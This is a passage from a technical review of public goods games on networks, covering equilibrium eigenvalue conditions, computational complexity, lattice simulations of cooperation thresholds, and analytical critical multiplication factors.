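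The prism and the network with two sets of three both have six players with three neighbours each. In the prism, two of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, so they share any adjustment. In the network with two sets, none of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, so all three adjust in full and the change rebounds. Long-distance links can have this effect in industry. Bramoullé and colleagues found that all firms do some research when links are mostly local, but only a few do any when links also reach distant regions.

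The condition is exact on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. On other networks it can be too strict. A star, for example, has a single equilibrium for every s below 1, and its hub contributes nothing once s reaches 1/n, where n is the number of leaves. The equilibrium in which the hub provides for everyone therefore requires perfect substitutes (s = 1), and disappears if the leaves value the hub's effort even 1% less than their own.

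When |λ_min| exceeds 1/s, at least one player contributes nothing in every stable equilibrium, even if all players have the same tastes and equivalent positions in the network. If contributions are perfect substitutes (s = 1), |λ_min| is always at least 1/s, because λ_min is −1 or lower on any network with a link.

### The largest eigenvalue and efficient provision

Players choosing their best reply ignore the benefit to their neighbours, so they provide too little. They could do better by agreeing to raise their efforts together, provided that each gains more from the others' increases than they lose from their own. Whether such an agreement exists depends on how benefits flow around the whole group. In *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, Elliott and Golub (2019) also reduced this question to an eigenvalue, but they used the largest eigenvalue of a different matrix instead of the smallest.

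For each pair of players i and j, the entry in their matrix is i's gain from one more unit of j's effort, divided by i's net loss from one more unit of i's own effort. If the largest eigenvalue is above 1, everyone would gain from small increases in effort in proportion to its eigenvector. If it is below 1, everyone would gain by cutting back in those proportions. An outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, when the largest eigenvalue is 1.

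If everyone on the square lattice makes the same effort, the largest eigenvalue is 4b′/(c − b′), where b′ is the value to each player of one more unit.

| Effort per player | Payoff per player | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (best-reply equilibrium) | 1.8 | unbounded |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 0.66 |

At the best-reply equilibrium, a small increase in effort leaves the contributor's net payoff unchanged but benefits four neighbours, so the ratio of their gain to the contributor's net loss has no upper limit. The efficient level of effort is 25 times higher than the equilibrium level.

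Many outcomes can be efficient, because players can share the burden in different ways. Elliott and Golub focus on Lindahl outcomes, which they justify as results of negotiation. Contributions in these outcomes are proportional to eigenvector centrality, which means that each player's effort equals the sum of the others' efforts, weighted by the entries of the matrix. A player therefore contributes a lot if they benefit strongly from others who contribute a lot. Lindahl outcomes describe a successful agreement, but players who follow their best replies would still want to break it.

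### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Goyal's procedure quickly finds a specialised equilibrium on any network with two-way links, but finding a good one is harder. In the "best-shot" game, which is the volunteer's dilemma played on a network, one provider in the neighbourhood is enough. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (2009) notes that the game's equilibria are exactly the maximal independent sets, and that a planner would want the one with the fewest providers. No known method finds this smallest set quickly on every large network.

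In other games where each player either contributes or doesn't, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be hard. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) proved in *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* that the general problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy, but no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

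Later work traced the difficulty to how a player's best reply changes with the number of contributing neighbours. In *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, Klimm and Stahlberg (2023) showed that an equilibrium always exists if players contribute only when the number of contributing neighbours is at or below some threshold, as in the best-shot game. They also showed that players in these games reach an equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps by taking turns to make best replies.

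In the threshold game described earlier, a player gained by contributing only when exactly three others did, so the best reply switches from no to yes and back as the number of other contributors rises. Gilboa and Nisan (2022), in *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, proved that for some simple best-reply patterns it is NP-complete to decide whether an equilibrium exists other than the one in which nobody contributes. Gilboa (2023), in *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games*, extended the hardness result to every pattern that switches in both directions and eventually stays at no.

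One-way benefits complicate the problem even when best replies are simple. A town that cleans a river helps those downstream but not those upstream. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, showed that the providers in a specialised equilibrium must then form a kernel, meaning that no provider benefits from another and every free rider benefits from at least one provider. If each town benefits only from the next one upstream, the town furthest upstream must provide, the second free rides, the third provides, and so on. This is the only specialised equilibrium, and any network without directed cycles also has exactly one.

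Three players in a one-way cycle have no specialised equilibrium. If the first provides, the second free rides, the third must provide, and the first no longer needs to. Their only equilibrium is for each to provide half of e*. Making one of the three links two-way is enough to create a specialised equilibrium. Huang and colleagues proved that turning one-way links into two-way ones never destroys a specialised equilibrium. Adding a link between players who previously had none can destroy one, as it did for Ann and Bob.

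Deciding whether a kernel exists is NP-complete. Allowing intermediate efforts guarantees an equilibrium, but Papadimitriou and Peng (2021) proved in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* that finding one is as hard as solving the problems in PPAD, a large class of problems whose solutions certainly exist but for which no fast general method is known.

All these results concern the worst case. Papadimitriou and Peng found fast algorithms for directed networks sufficiently similar to trees, and *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yang and Wang, 2020) does the same for yes-or-no contributions on two-way networks. The three-player cycle is also not typical of large random networks. If each possible one-way link is present with the same fixed probability, the chance that a specialised equilibrium exists approaches certainty as the number of players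 grows.

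## Overlapping groups on a lattice and the clustering of cooperators

A lattice can make a large difference when players copy successful neighbours, though it makes none when they calculate their best reply in the linear game. Copying creates clusters of cooperators who mostly share groups with one another. These cooperators can earn more than nearby defectors even when the multiplication factor r is too low for cooperators to survive in a well-mixed population.

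### Five groups of five

In the standard construction, which *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) also uses, each player hosts a game for a group made up of themselves and all their neighbours. Each player also joins the games their neighbours host and uses the same strategy in every game. On a square lattice with four neighbours per player, each player therefore belongs to five groups of five. With c = 1, a cooperator contributes one unit to each of the five pots.

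A player's twelve group-mates do not all count equally. Each player shares two groups with each of their four neighbours, two with each of the four players diagonally next to them, and one with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, use these numbers as weights. Let n₂ be the number of cooperators among the eight players who share two groups with a given player, and n₁ the number among the four who share one. The payoffs are

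cooperator: r(5 + 2n₂ + n₁)/5 − 5

defector: r(2n₂ + n₁)/5

The 5 in the cooperator's brackets counts their own contributions, one to each group.

### Earnings at a border

Suppose that cooperators fill the left half of the lattice and defectors the right half, with a straight border between them. The two players who face each other across the border belong to groups with these numbers of cooperators:

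| Host of the group | Border cooperator's group | Border defector's group |
|---|---|---|
| The player | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbour above | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbour below | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbour to the left | 5 | 4 |
| Neighbour to the right | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 7 |

The cooperator earns 18r/5 − 5 and the defector 7r/5, so the cooperator earns more when r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.27. At r = 3, the cooperator earns 5.8 and the defector 4.2. In a well-mixed population, cooperators would need an r above 5.

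A lone cooperator surrounded by defectors does far worse. They are the only contributor in all five groups and earn r − 5, while each neighbour shares two of those groups and earns 2r/5. The lone cooperator leads only when r exceeds 25/3, or about 8.33, which is worse than the well-mixed requirement. The same calculation for other arrangements gives:

| Arrangement | Cooperator earns | Adjacent defector earns | Cooperator leads when r is above |
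|---|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator | r − 5 | 0.4r | 8.33 |
| Tip of a cross of five cooperators, next to a defector between two arms | 2.4r − 5 | 1.2r | 4.17 |
| Corner of a block of nine cooperators | 2.6r − 5 | r | 3.13 |
| Straight border | 3.6r − 5 | 1.4r | 2.27 |
| Step in a border, where a row of cooperators ends | 3r − 5 | 2r | 5 |
| Cooperator next to a lone defector | 4.6r − 5 | 4r | 8.33 |

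Cooperators therefore need other cooperators nearby, and they do better in a compact cluster than in a straggling one. Flores and colleagues tested this by placing a single cluster among defectors at r = 4, with almost no noise in the copying. Clusters of up to three cooperators always died out. Larger clusters did better up to a size of nine, after which extra members made little difference. The payoffs in the table fit this result. At r = 4, the tips of a cross earn 4.6, less than the 4.8 earned by the defectors between its arms, but the corners of a block of nine earn 5.4, while the defectors next to them earn 4.

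### Why a straight border is not enough

Cooperators would survive whenever r was above 2.27 if borders stayed straight, but borders become uneven as players switch strategies. When one border defector switches to cooperation, the new cooperator sticks out from the row and earns less than the defectors on either side unless r is above 8.33. If several neighbouring players switch, they form a partial row, and the cooperator at its end still needs an r above 5. For r between 2.27 and 5, cooperators therefore tend to gain ground along straight stretches and lose it at steps. The survival threshold depends on how often each arrangement occurs, which has to be found by simulation.

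Flores and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a simpler game, in which players receive income only from the group they host. In this game, a straight border favours cooperators once r exceeds one third of the group size, but defectors invade far more often than cooperators expand, so cooperators still die out. When they redrew each player's group-mates at random at every step, cooperators survived only if r exceeded the group size. Restricting players to small groups therefore does not help cooperators unless they can also cluster.

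### Thresholds in simulations

Most simulations use pairwise comparison with noise K. At K = 0.5, a player copies somebody who earns one unit less about 12% of the time, but this almost never happens at K = 0.1.

| Game on a square lattice, groups of five | Cooperators survive above r = | Defectors die out above r = |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population, for comparison | 5 | 5 |
| Income from all five groups, K = 0.5 | 3.74 | 5.49 |
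| Income from the hosted group only, K = 0.1 | about 4.5 | about 5 |
| Players never copy a lower earner | 2.4 | 3.1 |

*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) uses r = 3.74 as the benchmark for whether conditions are harsh or lenient for cooperators. The lattice also helps defectors, who survive up to r = 5.49 but would disappear above r = 5 in a well-mixed population. Cooperators and defectors coexist between r = 3.74 and r = 5.49, whereas they cannot coexist in the well-mixed linear game.

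An earlier version of the game, in which each player's income comes from only one group, appears in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002). The lattices had 400 to 2,000 players on a side, and players updated their strategies by pairwise comparison with K = 0.1 and a small cost of switching. Cooperators survived above r = 4.526. As r fell towards this threshold, their share fell smoothly to zero, and just above it they lived in isolated colonies that wandered, merged and split. Szabó and Hauert also estimated the threshold with the pair approximation, which tracks how often each combination of strategies occurs in neighbouring pairs but ignores larger patterns. The estimate was only 2.694, so the larger patterns must account for most of the difficulty cooperators have in surviving.

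The lowest thresholds in the table come from *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (Hauert and Szabó, 2003). Players in that study never copied a lower earner, and copied a higher earner with a probability proportional to the difference in average payoff. Cooperators survived at r = 2.4, close to the border value of 2.27. The copying rule can therefore affect the threshold as much as the lattice does.

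Researchers have only recently begun to derive such thresholds mathematically. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, studied the one-group game on random networks where everyone has four neighbours. Their equations track how many of the neighbours of cooperators and defectors cooperate. Without noise, cooperators survive from r = 2.5 in both the equations and the simulations. On the square lattice, Flores and colleagues found that cooperators in the one-group game die out below r = 5 when there is almost no noise. Both networks have four neighbours per player and few or no triangles. A likely reason for the difference in thresholds is that the lattice has many loops of four players, so a defector beside a cluster of cooperators can often exploit two or three of them at once.

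Takiguchi and Nemoto also explain why a few defectors can last a long time when r is high. In the one-group game, a lone defector always earns one unit more than the surrounding cooperators, so a neighbour copies the defector. But each of two adjacent defectors earns 3r/5, and their cooperating neighbours earn 4r/5 − 1, which is more if r is above 5. One of the pair therefore switches back to cooperating, though not necessarily the original defector. Without noise, these clusters move around the network and merge when they meet, until only one remains.

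### Noise and the links that groups create

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, asked whether some randomness, or noise, in copying helps cooperators. They compared two-player games with games played by whole neighbourhoods, on lattices with 400 to 1,600 players on a side. In two-player games on the square lattice, cooperators survived at the lowest r when noise was moderate. With very little or very much noise, the lattice gave them no advantage over a well-mixed population. When players received income from five groups of five, the lowest r at which cooperators survived fell steadily as noise decreased.

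Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the change to shared groups. A square lattice has no triangles, but a neighbourhood group connects players who are not neighbours, which has much the same effect as adding triangles. They found the same change on the honeycomb lattice, where everyone has three neighbours, and on random networks with four neighbours per player. On the triangular lattice, which already has triangles, low noise was best with or without larger groups.

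The one-group game supports this explanation, because its players still form groups of five but receive no income from players two steps away. Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, varied the contribution c, which has the same effect as changing the noise to K/c. On the square lattice with K = 0.1, cooperators who contributed 0.5, 1 and 2 units needed an r of about 4.3, 4.58 and 4.8, respectively. As in two-player games, moderate noise gave the lowest threshold. On the triangular lattice, less noise always lowered the threshold.

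More triangles do not always mean more cooperation, however. The kagome lattice, made of triangles that meet at their corners, gives each player four neighbours, as the square lattice does. In their 2022 simulations, Flores and colleagues found more cooperation on the kagome lattice in the one-group game but more on the square lattice in the five-group game. But when only 10% of players cooperated at the start, cooperators in the five-group game survived on the kagome lattice and not on the square one, where they needed larger clusters to spread.

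### Players who abstain

In the models described so far, everyone has to take part. Szabó and Hauert added a third type, the loner, who stays out of the game for a small fixed income. The remaining members divide the pot, and anyone left without a partner receives the loner's income.

The three types can replace one another in a cycle. Defectors exploit cooperators, loners earn more than defectors who have nobody left to exploit, and cooperators earn more than loners once they can form groups without many defectors. Loners also make groups smaller, which can remove the dilemma, as in a group of two at r = 3.

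In the one-group game with a loner's income of 1, Szabó and Hauert found three outcomes:

| r | Who survives |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Loners only |
| 2 to 4.60 | Cooperators, defectors and loners |
| Above 4.60 | Cooperators, and defectors if r is not too high |

When r is below 2, even an all-cooperator group earns less than loners. In the middle range, waves of the three types travel across the lattice. Without loners, defectors would take over in almost all of this range. Just above r = 2, defectors become so rare that they can die out by chance on a small lattice, leaving only cooperators.

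The option to abstain helps cooperators survive more than it raises their payoff. Hauert and Szabó (2003) found that where cooperators, defectors and loners coexist in groups of five or more, the average payoff stays close to what loners earn. Players do about as well as they would without the game, though much better than if they had to play and everyone defected.

### Larger groups

Hauert concludes in his tutorial that larger groups need a higher multiplication factor because defectors exploit them more efficiently. Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, conclude that large groups promote cooperation. Both are right, because Hauert refers to r itself and Szolnoki and Perc to the marginal return, r/G. The thresholds in Hauert and Szabó (2003) show both trends:

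| Group size | r needed for survival | r/G | r needed if players can abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 3.265 | 0.36 | 2.03 |

A loner earns 0.8 here, so no group can outperform loners when r is below 1.8. Letting players abstain removes most of the extra difficulty of larger groups.

The border calculation shows why r rises while r/G falls as groups grow. If each group is a square block of s by s players, then G = s². Each of a border cooperator's groups lies one column closer to the cooperators' side than the matching group of the defector opposite, so it contains s more cooperators. The cooperator earns sr/G more from each pot but contributes 1, and so does better than the defector when r exceeds G/s, which equals s. The required r therefore grows with the square root of group size, so a group with nine times as many players needs only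 three times the multiplication factor.

Szolnoki and Perc simulated groups of 5 to 445 players on the square lattice, with noise proportional to group size. When players could copy anyone in the group they hosted, cooperators died out at r/G = 0.74 in groups of 5 and at 0.24 in groups of 301, both slightly below the survival thresholds. These values correspond to r = 3.7 and r = 72, so cooperators in larger groups need a much higher r but can survive with a much smaller return on each unit they contribute. In a well-mixed population, groups of 301 would need an r above 301.

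Szolnoki and Perc found no sign that the lattice behaved like a well-mixed population at any group size they tested, even when each player interacted with hundreds of others. Large groups on a lattice are not random samples, because players near the middle of a cooperative region share their groups mostly with cooperators, unlike players elsewhere. The advantage was greatest when players drew income from many people but copied only their immediate neighbours. It shrank when they could copy anyone in any of their groups. Under that rule, cooperators in groups of 445 died out even at r/G = 0.6 (r = 267).

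Large groups also reward rare defectors. With square blocks, the cooperators directly next to a lone defector earn more than the defector only if r exceeds s × G:

| Group | r at which a straight border favours cooperators | Well-mixed threshold | r at which cooperators earn more than an adjacent lone defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 9 by 9 | 9 | 81 | 729 |
| 21 by 21 | 21 | 441 | 9,261 |

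This helps explain an unusual pattern that Szolnoki and Perc observed. When cooperators lost in groups of five, their numbers fell steadily. In groups of 445, they first spread and almost eliminated the defectors. The few remaining defectors then earned so much that others copied them, and defectors took over the whole lattice. A simulation stopped before this reversal would have shown cooperators winning.

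### Selection, copying and equal contributions

All these thresholds depend on how strongly players respond to payoffs. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (2021) reports that multiplying every payoff by 0.266 raises the survival threshold in the five-group game from 3.74 to 4.33. This is the same as making copying nearly four times as noisy. In the one-group game on random networks, Takiguchi and Nemoto proved that the threshold approaches 5 as noise becomes very strong, so the network no longer helps at all. (Exact thresholds for the five-group game under weak selection require a separate calculation.)

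They also depend on players copying those who earn more. The idea that cooperators survive in clusters goes back to Nowak and May's two-player model of 1992. In that model, as *Promotion of cooperation on networks* (2009) explains, players always copied the highest earner in their neighbourhood if that neighbour earned more than they did. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) found that in two-player games the effect of the network largely disappears when players choose their best reply instead. In the linear public goods game it disappears completely, and clusters of cooperators would dissolve at any r below 5. Experiments are needed to test whether real people copy higher earners.

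Finally, the standard model assumes that cooperators contribute the same amount to every group. Flores and colleagues (2023) let players in the one-group game copy a neighbour's contribution along with the strategy. Large contributors then sometimes survived at the expense of small ones, because a small contributor next to a large one benefits much as a defector does but still loses to defectors. At r = 4.77, cooperators who gave 2 units died out on their own but survived next to those who gave 0.5. Total cooperation was lower than if every cooperator had given 0.5.

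Contributing selectively can help cooperators much more. Perc and colleagues describe simulations in which some players contribute to a group only if it contains enough other cooperators. In *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012), the most cautious of these players required all four other members to be cooperators. When the initial population was split equally among these cautious players, unconditional cooperators and defectors, the defectors died out even as r approached 1. At the edge of a cluster, cautious players contribute to groups further inside but not to groups that include defectors, so the defectors have nothing to exploit.

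## Calculating the return at which a network favours cooperation

In simulations, the threshold at which cooperation survives depends on the noise and the copying rule, and researchers have to estimate it separately for each network. When payoffs affect copying only slightly, they can calculate the critical multiplication factor r* instead. The first formulas covered donation games on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. The theory now covers public goods games on any network, although some of its thresholds are so high that contributors would get back at least what they put in even if nobody else contributed.

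### The rule for two-player games

For donation games with benefit b and cost c, Ohtsuki and colleagues showed in 2006 that death-birth copying on a large network where everyone has k neighbours favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

With four neighbours, help has to be worth more than four times what it costs.

They derived the rule with pair approximation. As Wang and colleagues explain, the method assumes an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for everyone and no triangles. It tracks the share x of cooperators and the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. Under weak selection these change at very different speeds. Copying rearranges strategies among neighbours quickly, while payoffs move x only slowly, so the local arrangement has time to settle at

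chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates: [(k − 2)x + 1]/(k − 1)

chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates: (k − 2)x/(k − 1).

With k = 4 and half the population cooperating, these are two thirds and one third. The gap between them is 1/(k − 1) at every x.

The rule follows from this gap. Suppose a player dies, and a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. Each has k − 1 neighbours besides the dead player, and the cooperator has on average (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 more cooperator among them. The cooperator therefore receives one extra b, but loses c for each of its k neighbours.

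Under pairwise comparison, the cooperator and the defector are each other's neighbours. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, which cancels the advantage. The cooperator therefore loses kc and gets no extra benefit, so no value of b is high enough to favour cooperation.

### Public goods games on regular networks

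Li, Broom and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations*, extended pair approximation to games in overlapping groups of neighbours. For the linear game under death-birth, they found that cooperators spread if

r > G²/(G + 2).

For groups of five this is 3.57, compared with 5 in a well-mixed population.

The same kind of count explains the formula. Compare a cooperator and a defector who compete for a dead player's place, and add up the contributions in all the pots each of them shares:

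| Source of the difference | Extra contributions in the cooperator's pots |
|---|---|
| The cooperator's own contributions | G |
| Other neighbours (one more cooperator, who shares two groups) | 2 |
| Players two steps away through those neighbours | 1 |
| The two rivals themselves, who both belong to the dead player's group | −1 |
| Total | G + 2 |

Each extra contribution returns r/G, and the cooperator pays G units, one per group, so the cooperator does better if r(G + 2)/G exceeds G. Most of the extra return comes from the cooperator's own money. Neighbours add only two units whatever the group size, so the network's advantage shrinks as groups grow.

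Pair approximation ignores triangles. Wang and Su give the exact result for large regular networks that look the same from every player's position, where C is the clustering:

pairwise comparison: r* = G

death-birth: r* = G²/[(G − 2)C + G + 2].

| Lattice | Group size | Clustering | r* under death-birth | r* if there were no triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, four neighbours | 5 | 0 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
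| Triangular, six neighbours | 7 | 0.40 | 4.45 | 5.44 |
| Square, eight neighbours | 9 | 0.43 | 5.79 | 7.36 |

Under pairwise comparison the network makes no difference. Even the correction for a finite population is the same as for random groups.

Networks can also hinder cooperation when the game is not linear. Li and colleagues analysed the threshold game in which the pot pays out only if every member contributes. With groups of five and r = 3, their formulas predict that cooperators take over a network with four neighbours per player if they start above 72% of the population, slightly below the 76% needed in a well-mixed population. When r is below about 2.24, the network requires the higher starting share. At r = 1.3, cooperators starting above 94% would still take over a well-mixed population, but on the network they die out from any starting share. Li and colleagues attribute this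 to the edges of clusters, where cooperators lose what they contribute to groups that include defectors, while defectors deep inside their own cluster lose nothing.

### Structure coefficients

Peña and colleagues separated the effect of the network from that of the game. Their players take part in only one group, made up of themselves and their neighbours. Let a_j be the payoff of a cooperator with j cooperators among the other G − 1 members, and b_j that of a defector. Death-birth copying then favours cooperation if

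Σ ς_j (a_j − b_(G−1−j)) > 0.

The bracket compares a cooperator's payoff with what the same player would get if everyone in the group switched strategies. The weights ς_j are the structure coefficients. They add up to 1 and depend on the network and the copying rule but not on the payoffs, so one set of weights serves for every game. For large populations and groups of four, they are:

| Cooperators among the other three | Well-mixed population | Random network with three neighbours each |
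|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 3 | 25% | 31% |

The network gives more weight to groups in which a cooperator meets other cooperators. In a linear game only the average of j matters, and it is (k + 1)/2 on the network and k/2 in a well-mixed population. This difference of one half reproduces the rule b/c > k. For the linear public goods game with one group per player, the same difference gives r* = G/2, or 2.5 for groups of five. Adding the groups that neighbours host raises r* to 3.57, because more of each contribution then goes to players further away. Peña and colleagues likewise found that, on a ring, playing in one group favoured cooperation more than playing in all the overlapping groups.

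The volunteer's dilemma depends on a single coefficient. If a mixed group switches strategies, somebody still provides the good, and a cooperator who becomes a defector merely saves c. Only a group made up entirely of cooperators loses the good by switching. Cooperation therefore succeeds if b/c exceeds 1/ς_(G−1), which gives:

| Neighbours | Well-mixed population | Random network with equal degrees |
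|---|---|---|
| 2 (a ring) | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.46 |
| 6 | 7 | 6.72 |
| 8 | 9 | 8.82 |

Peña and colleagues checked these values by simulating 100 players at a selection strength of 0.01, with ten million runs per estimate. The results for random networks matched the formula. On lattices, and on rings with four or more neighbours per player, the b/c required was higher than the formula predicts. With six or more neighbours, it was higher even than in a well-mixed population, so spatial structure made volunteering harder to establish.

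The coefficients also extend to groups whose members have different roles. Su, Zhou and Wang (2018), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity*, studied goods that require a contribution from each of two kinds of player, as when army ants with different tasks carry prey together. They compared these with goods that any two contributors can provide. Requiring both kinds made cooperation much easier to establish when few of a player's neighbours shared the player's kind, but much harder when nearly all of them did.

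### Any network, from meeting times

Wang and Su removed the requirement that everyone have the same number of neighbours by tracing strategies backwards in time. A player copied their strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from one of their own neighbours, and so on. Under weak selection, this line of descent is almost a random walk on the network. If the walks from two players meet, both strategies come from the same ancestor and must be identical. The longer two walks take to meet on average, the more likely the two players are to have different strategies.

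Let τ_ij be the expected number of steps until the walks from players i and j meet, if one of the two walks, chosen at random, moves at each step. Then τ_ii = 0, and for two different players

τ_ij = 1 + ½(average of τ_lj over i's neighbours l) + ½(average of τ_il over j's neighbours l).

Writing this down for every pair gives a set of linear equations that a computer can solve. The next quantity compares how closely i's groups are related to i and to a rival j:

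Υ_ij = average of (τ_jm − τ_im) over the members m of each of i's groups, and then over those groups.

It is large if the people who pay into i's pots, including i, are likelier to share i's strategy than j's. The critical multiplication factor is

r* = (average τ_ij)/(average Υ_ij).

Under pairwise comparison, both averages run over pairs of neighbours. Under death-birth, they run over pairs connected by a two-step random walk, because those players compete for the same vacant place. In both cases, each player is weighted in proportion to their degree. The condition r > r* means that a cooperator's extra return, proportional to rΥ, must exceed the extra cost, proportional to τ.

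A star with one hub and four leaves illustrates the calculation. Under death-birth, a leaf that dies always takes the hub's strategy, and when the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it, so only pairs of leaves matter. The equations give a meeting time of 2.2 for the hub and a leaf, and 3.2 for two leaves. In a leaf's own group of two, the difference is 3.2 − 0 for the leaf and 2.2 − 2.2 for the hub, so the average is 1.6. In the hub's group, which contains both rivals, the differences cancel out. The average over the two groups is 0.8, and r* = 3.2/0.8 = 4.

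The payoffs lead to the same answer without random walks. Competing leaves receive equal shares of the hub's pot and benefit equally from the hub's contributions. A cooperating leaf differs only in paying 2c, one c to each group, and getting back rc/2 from the pot it shares only with the hub. It therefore earns more than a defecting leaf if r/2 > 2, or r > 4, for any number of leaves. Under pairwise comparison, r* depends on the size of the star and approaches 4 as the number of leaves grows.

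### Which networks have low thresholds

Stars are hopeless for cooperation in donation games, where no benefit is large enough. Linking the hubs of two stars solves that problem, and Wang and Su found that it helps in public goods games too. If m hubs all have links to one another and each has many leaves, then

pairwise comparison: r* = 4m/(2m − 1)

death-birth: r* = (12m − 4)/(9m − 7).

For two hubs these are 2.67 and 1.82, and for many hubs they approach 2 and 1.33. These figures assume that players compare their average payoff per group. If they compare total payoffs instead, r* for two joined stars under death-birth falls as the stars grow, from 1.54 with nine leaves per hub to 1.07 with a hundred. It approaches 1, the lowest value at which contributing still benefits the group. A likely reason is that a cooperating hub surrounded by cooperating leaves collects a gain from every leaf's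 group. Its high total payoff gives it a large advantage in the competition to replace the other hub when that hub dies.

Wang and Su generated more than 250,000 random networks of 100 players each to find out which features matter on less artificial networks. The critical factor r* rose with the average degree. Triangles lowered it in small-world networks, again mainly under death-birth updating. In scale-free networks, strengthening the tendency of new nodes to attach to well-connected ones first lowered r* slightly and then raised it.

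Two of the networks used to check the theory under pairwise comparison had an average degree of about 4. The critical factor was 5.59 on the random network and 5.75 on the scale-free one. It would be 5.21 on a regular network of the same size and degree, and also in random groups of five. Under this rule, uneven degrees therefore made conditions slightly worse for cooperation than having no network.

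Wang and Su also calculated r* for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. Under each copying rule they tried, about 99% had an r* of 30 or less, and the complete graph was the only network that never favoured cooperation. In the donation game, no network favoured cooperation under pairwise comparison, and more than half failed to do so under death-birth. The best networks for public goods games had few links. Among the 11,117 networks of eight players, the star ranked in the top 1% under pairwise comparison and in the top 8% under death-birth.

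Finally, they examined four networks from field data: alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, workmate preferences among 29 Australian pupils, a Florida food web of 69 groups of organisms, and physical contact among 17 barn swallows. They report r* as a multiple of the average degree, with a range that covers different copying rules and ways of counting payoffs.

| Network | r* divided by average degree |
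|---|---|
| Tribes | 1.83 to 2.33 |
| Pupils | 1.44 to 2.13 |
| Food web | 1.37 to 2.03 |
| Barn swallows | 1.58 to 2.24 |

Wang and Su conclude from these results that public goods games could be a promising way for cooperation to emerge in real populations. They add that the thresholds are higher than on regular networks with the same average degree, so networks cannot fully explain cooperation.

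### Does a dilemma remain at r*?

A low r* is impressive only if players at that point would still do better by defecting. A player who pays one unit into each of their groups gets back r divided by the group's size from each. Contributing costs more than it returns only if

r < (number of groups)/(sum of 1/size over those groups).

The right-hand side is the harmonic mean of the sizes of the player's groups. When r is above this mean, contributing gives the player a higher payoff than free riding, whatever the others do, so the player no longer faces a dilemma.

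On a regular network all groups have size G, so the harmonic mean is G. On a star with n leaves, a leaf belongs to one group of 2 and one of n + 1, so the harmonic mean is 4(n + 1)/(n + 3), which is always below 4. A leaf gains by contributing once r exceeds 3.33 with nine leaves, or 3.92 with a hundred. The hub gains once r exceeds a value just above 2. Copying therefore starts to favour cooperation on a star only after every player gains by contributing.

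The next table gives the same comparison for other large networks. A ceiling fan is a star whose leaves are linked in pairs, so each pair forms a triangle with the hub.

| Network | r*, pairwise comparison | r*, death-birth | Contributing pays a leaf (or any lattice player) above | Contributing pays a hub above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 5 | 3.57 | 5 | – |
| Square lattice, eight neighbours | 9 | 5.79 | 9 | – |
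| Star | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ceiling fan | 5.25 | 3.38 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Two joined stars | 2.67 | 1.82 | 4 | 2 |
| Many joined stars | 2 | 1.33 | 4 | 2 |

On the lattices, death-birth favours cooperation while contributing is still a sacrifice, but pairwise comparison does not. The clearest case is joined stars, where cooperation succeeds under death-birth at values of r at which both hubs and leaves lose by contributing. This happens even with two hubs and nine leaves each, where r* is 1.96 but contributing benefits a hub only above 2.35 and a leaf only above 3.38. Under pairwise comparison, the leaves of large joined stars still face a dilemma at r*, but the hubs do not.

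This makes the small networks look much less favourable. Groups in a network of at most eight players have at most eight members, so every player profits from contributing once r exceeds 8. An upper limit of 30 for r* therefore allows many values at which no dilemma remains. In the extreme case of three players in a line, the middle player gains from contributing above r = 2.25 and the other two above 2.4, yet r* is 4 under death-birth and 8.57 under pairwise comparison. At r = 8, all three would gain by contributing, but copying the more successful neighbour under pairwise comparison would still favour defection.

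For the field networks, the average return on a player's own units is enough to show the problem. If everyone contributes one unit to each of their groups, the members of a group together get back r from their own units, whatever the group's size. Each player hosts one group, and the average player belongs to as many groups as the average degree plus one, so the average return on one's own unit is r/(average degree + 1). The tribes have an average degree of 7.25, so a unit returns more than one unit to its contributor, on average, once r exceeds 8.25. Their r* lies between 13.3 and 16.9, and at such values none of the 16 tribes could face a dilemma, however the same number of links were arranged. On the other three networks, r* also exceeds the average degree plus one, provided that the average degree is above 2.7. Food webs and school classes usually have a higher average degree than that,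 though some individual players could still face a dilemma.

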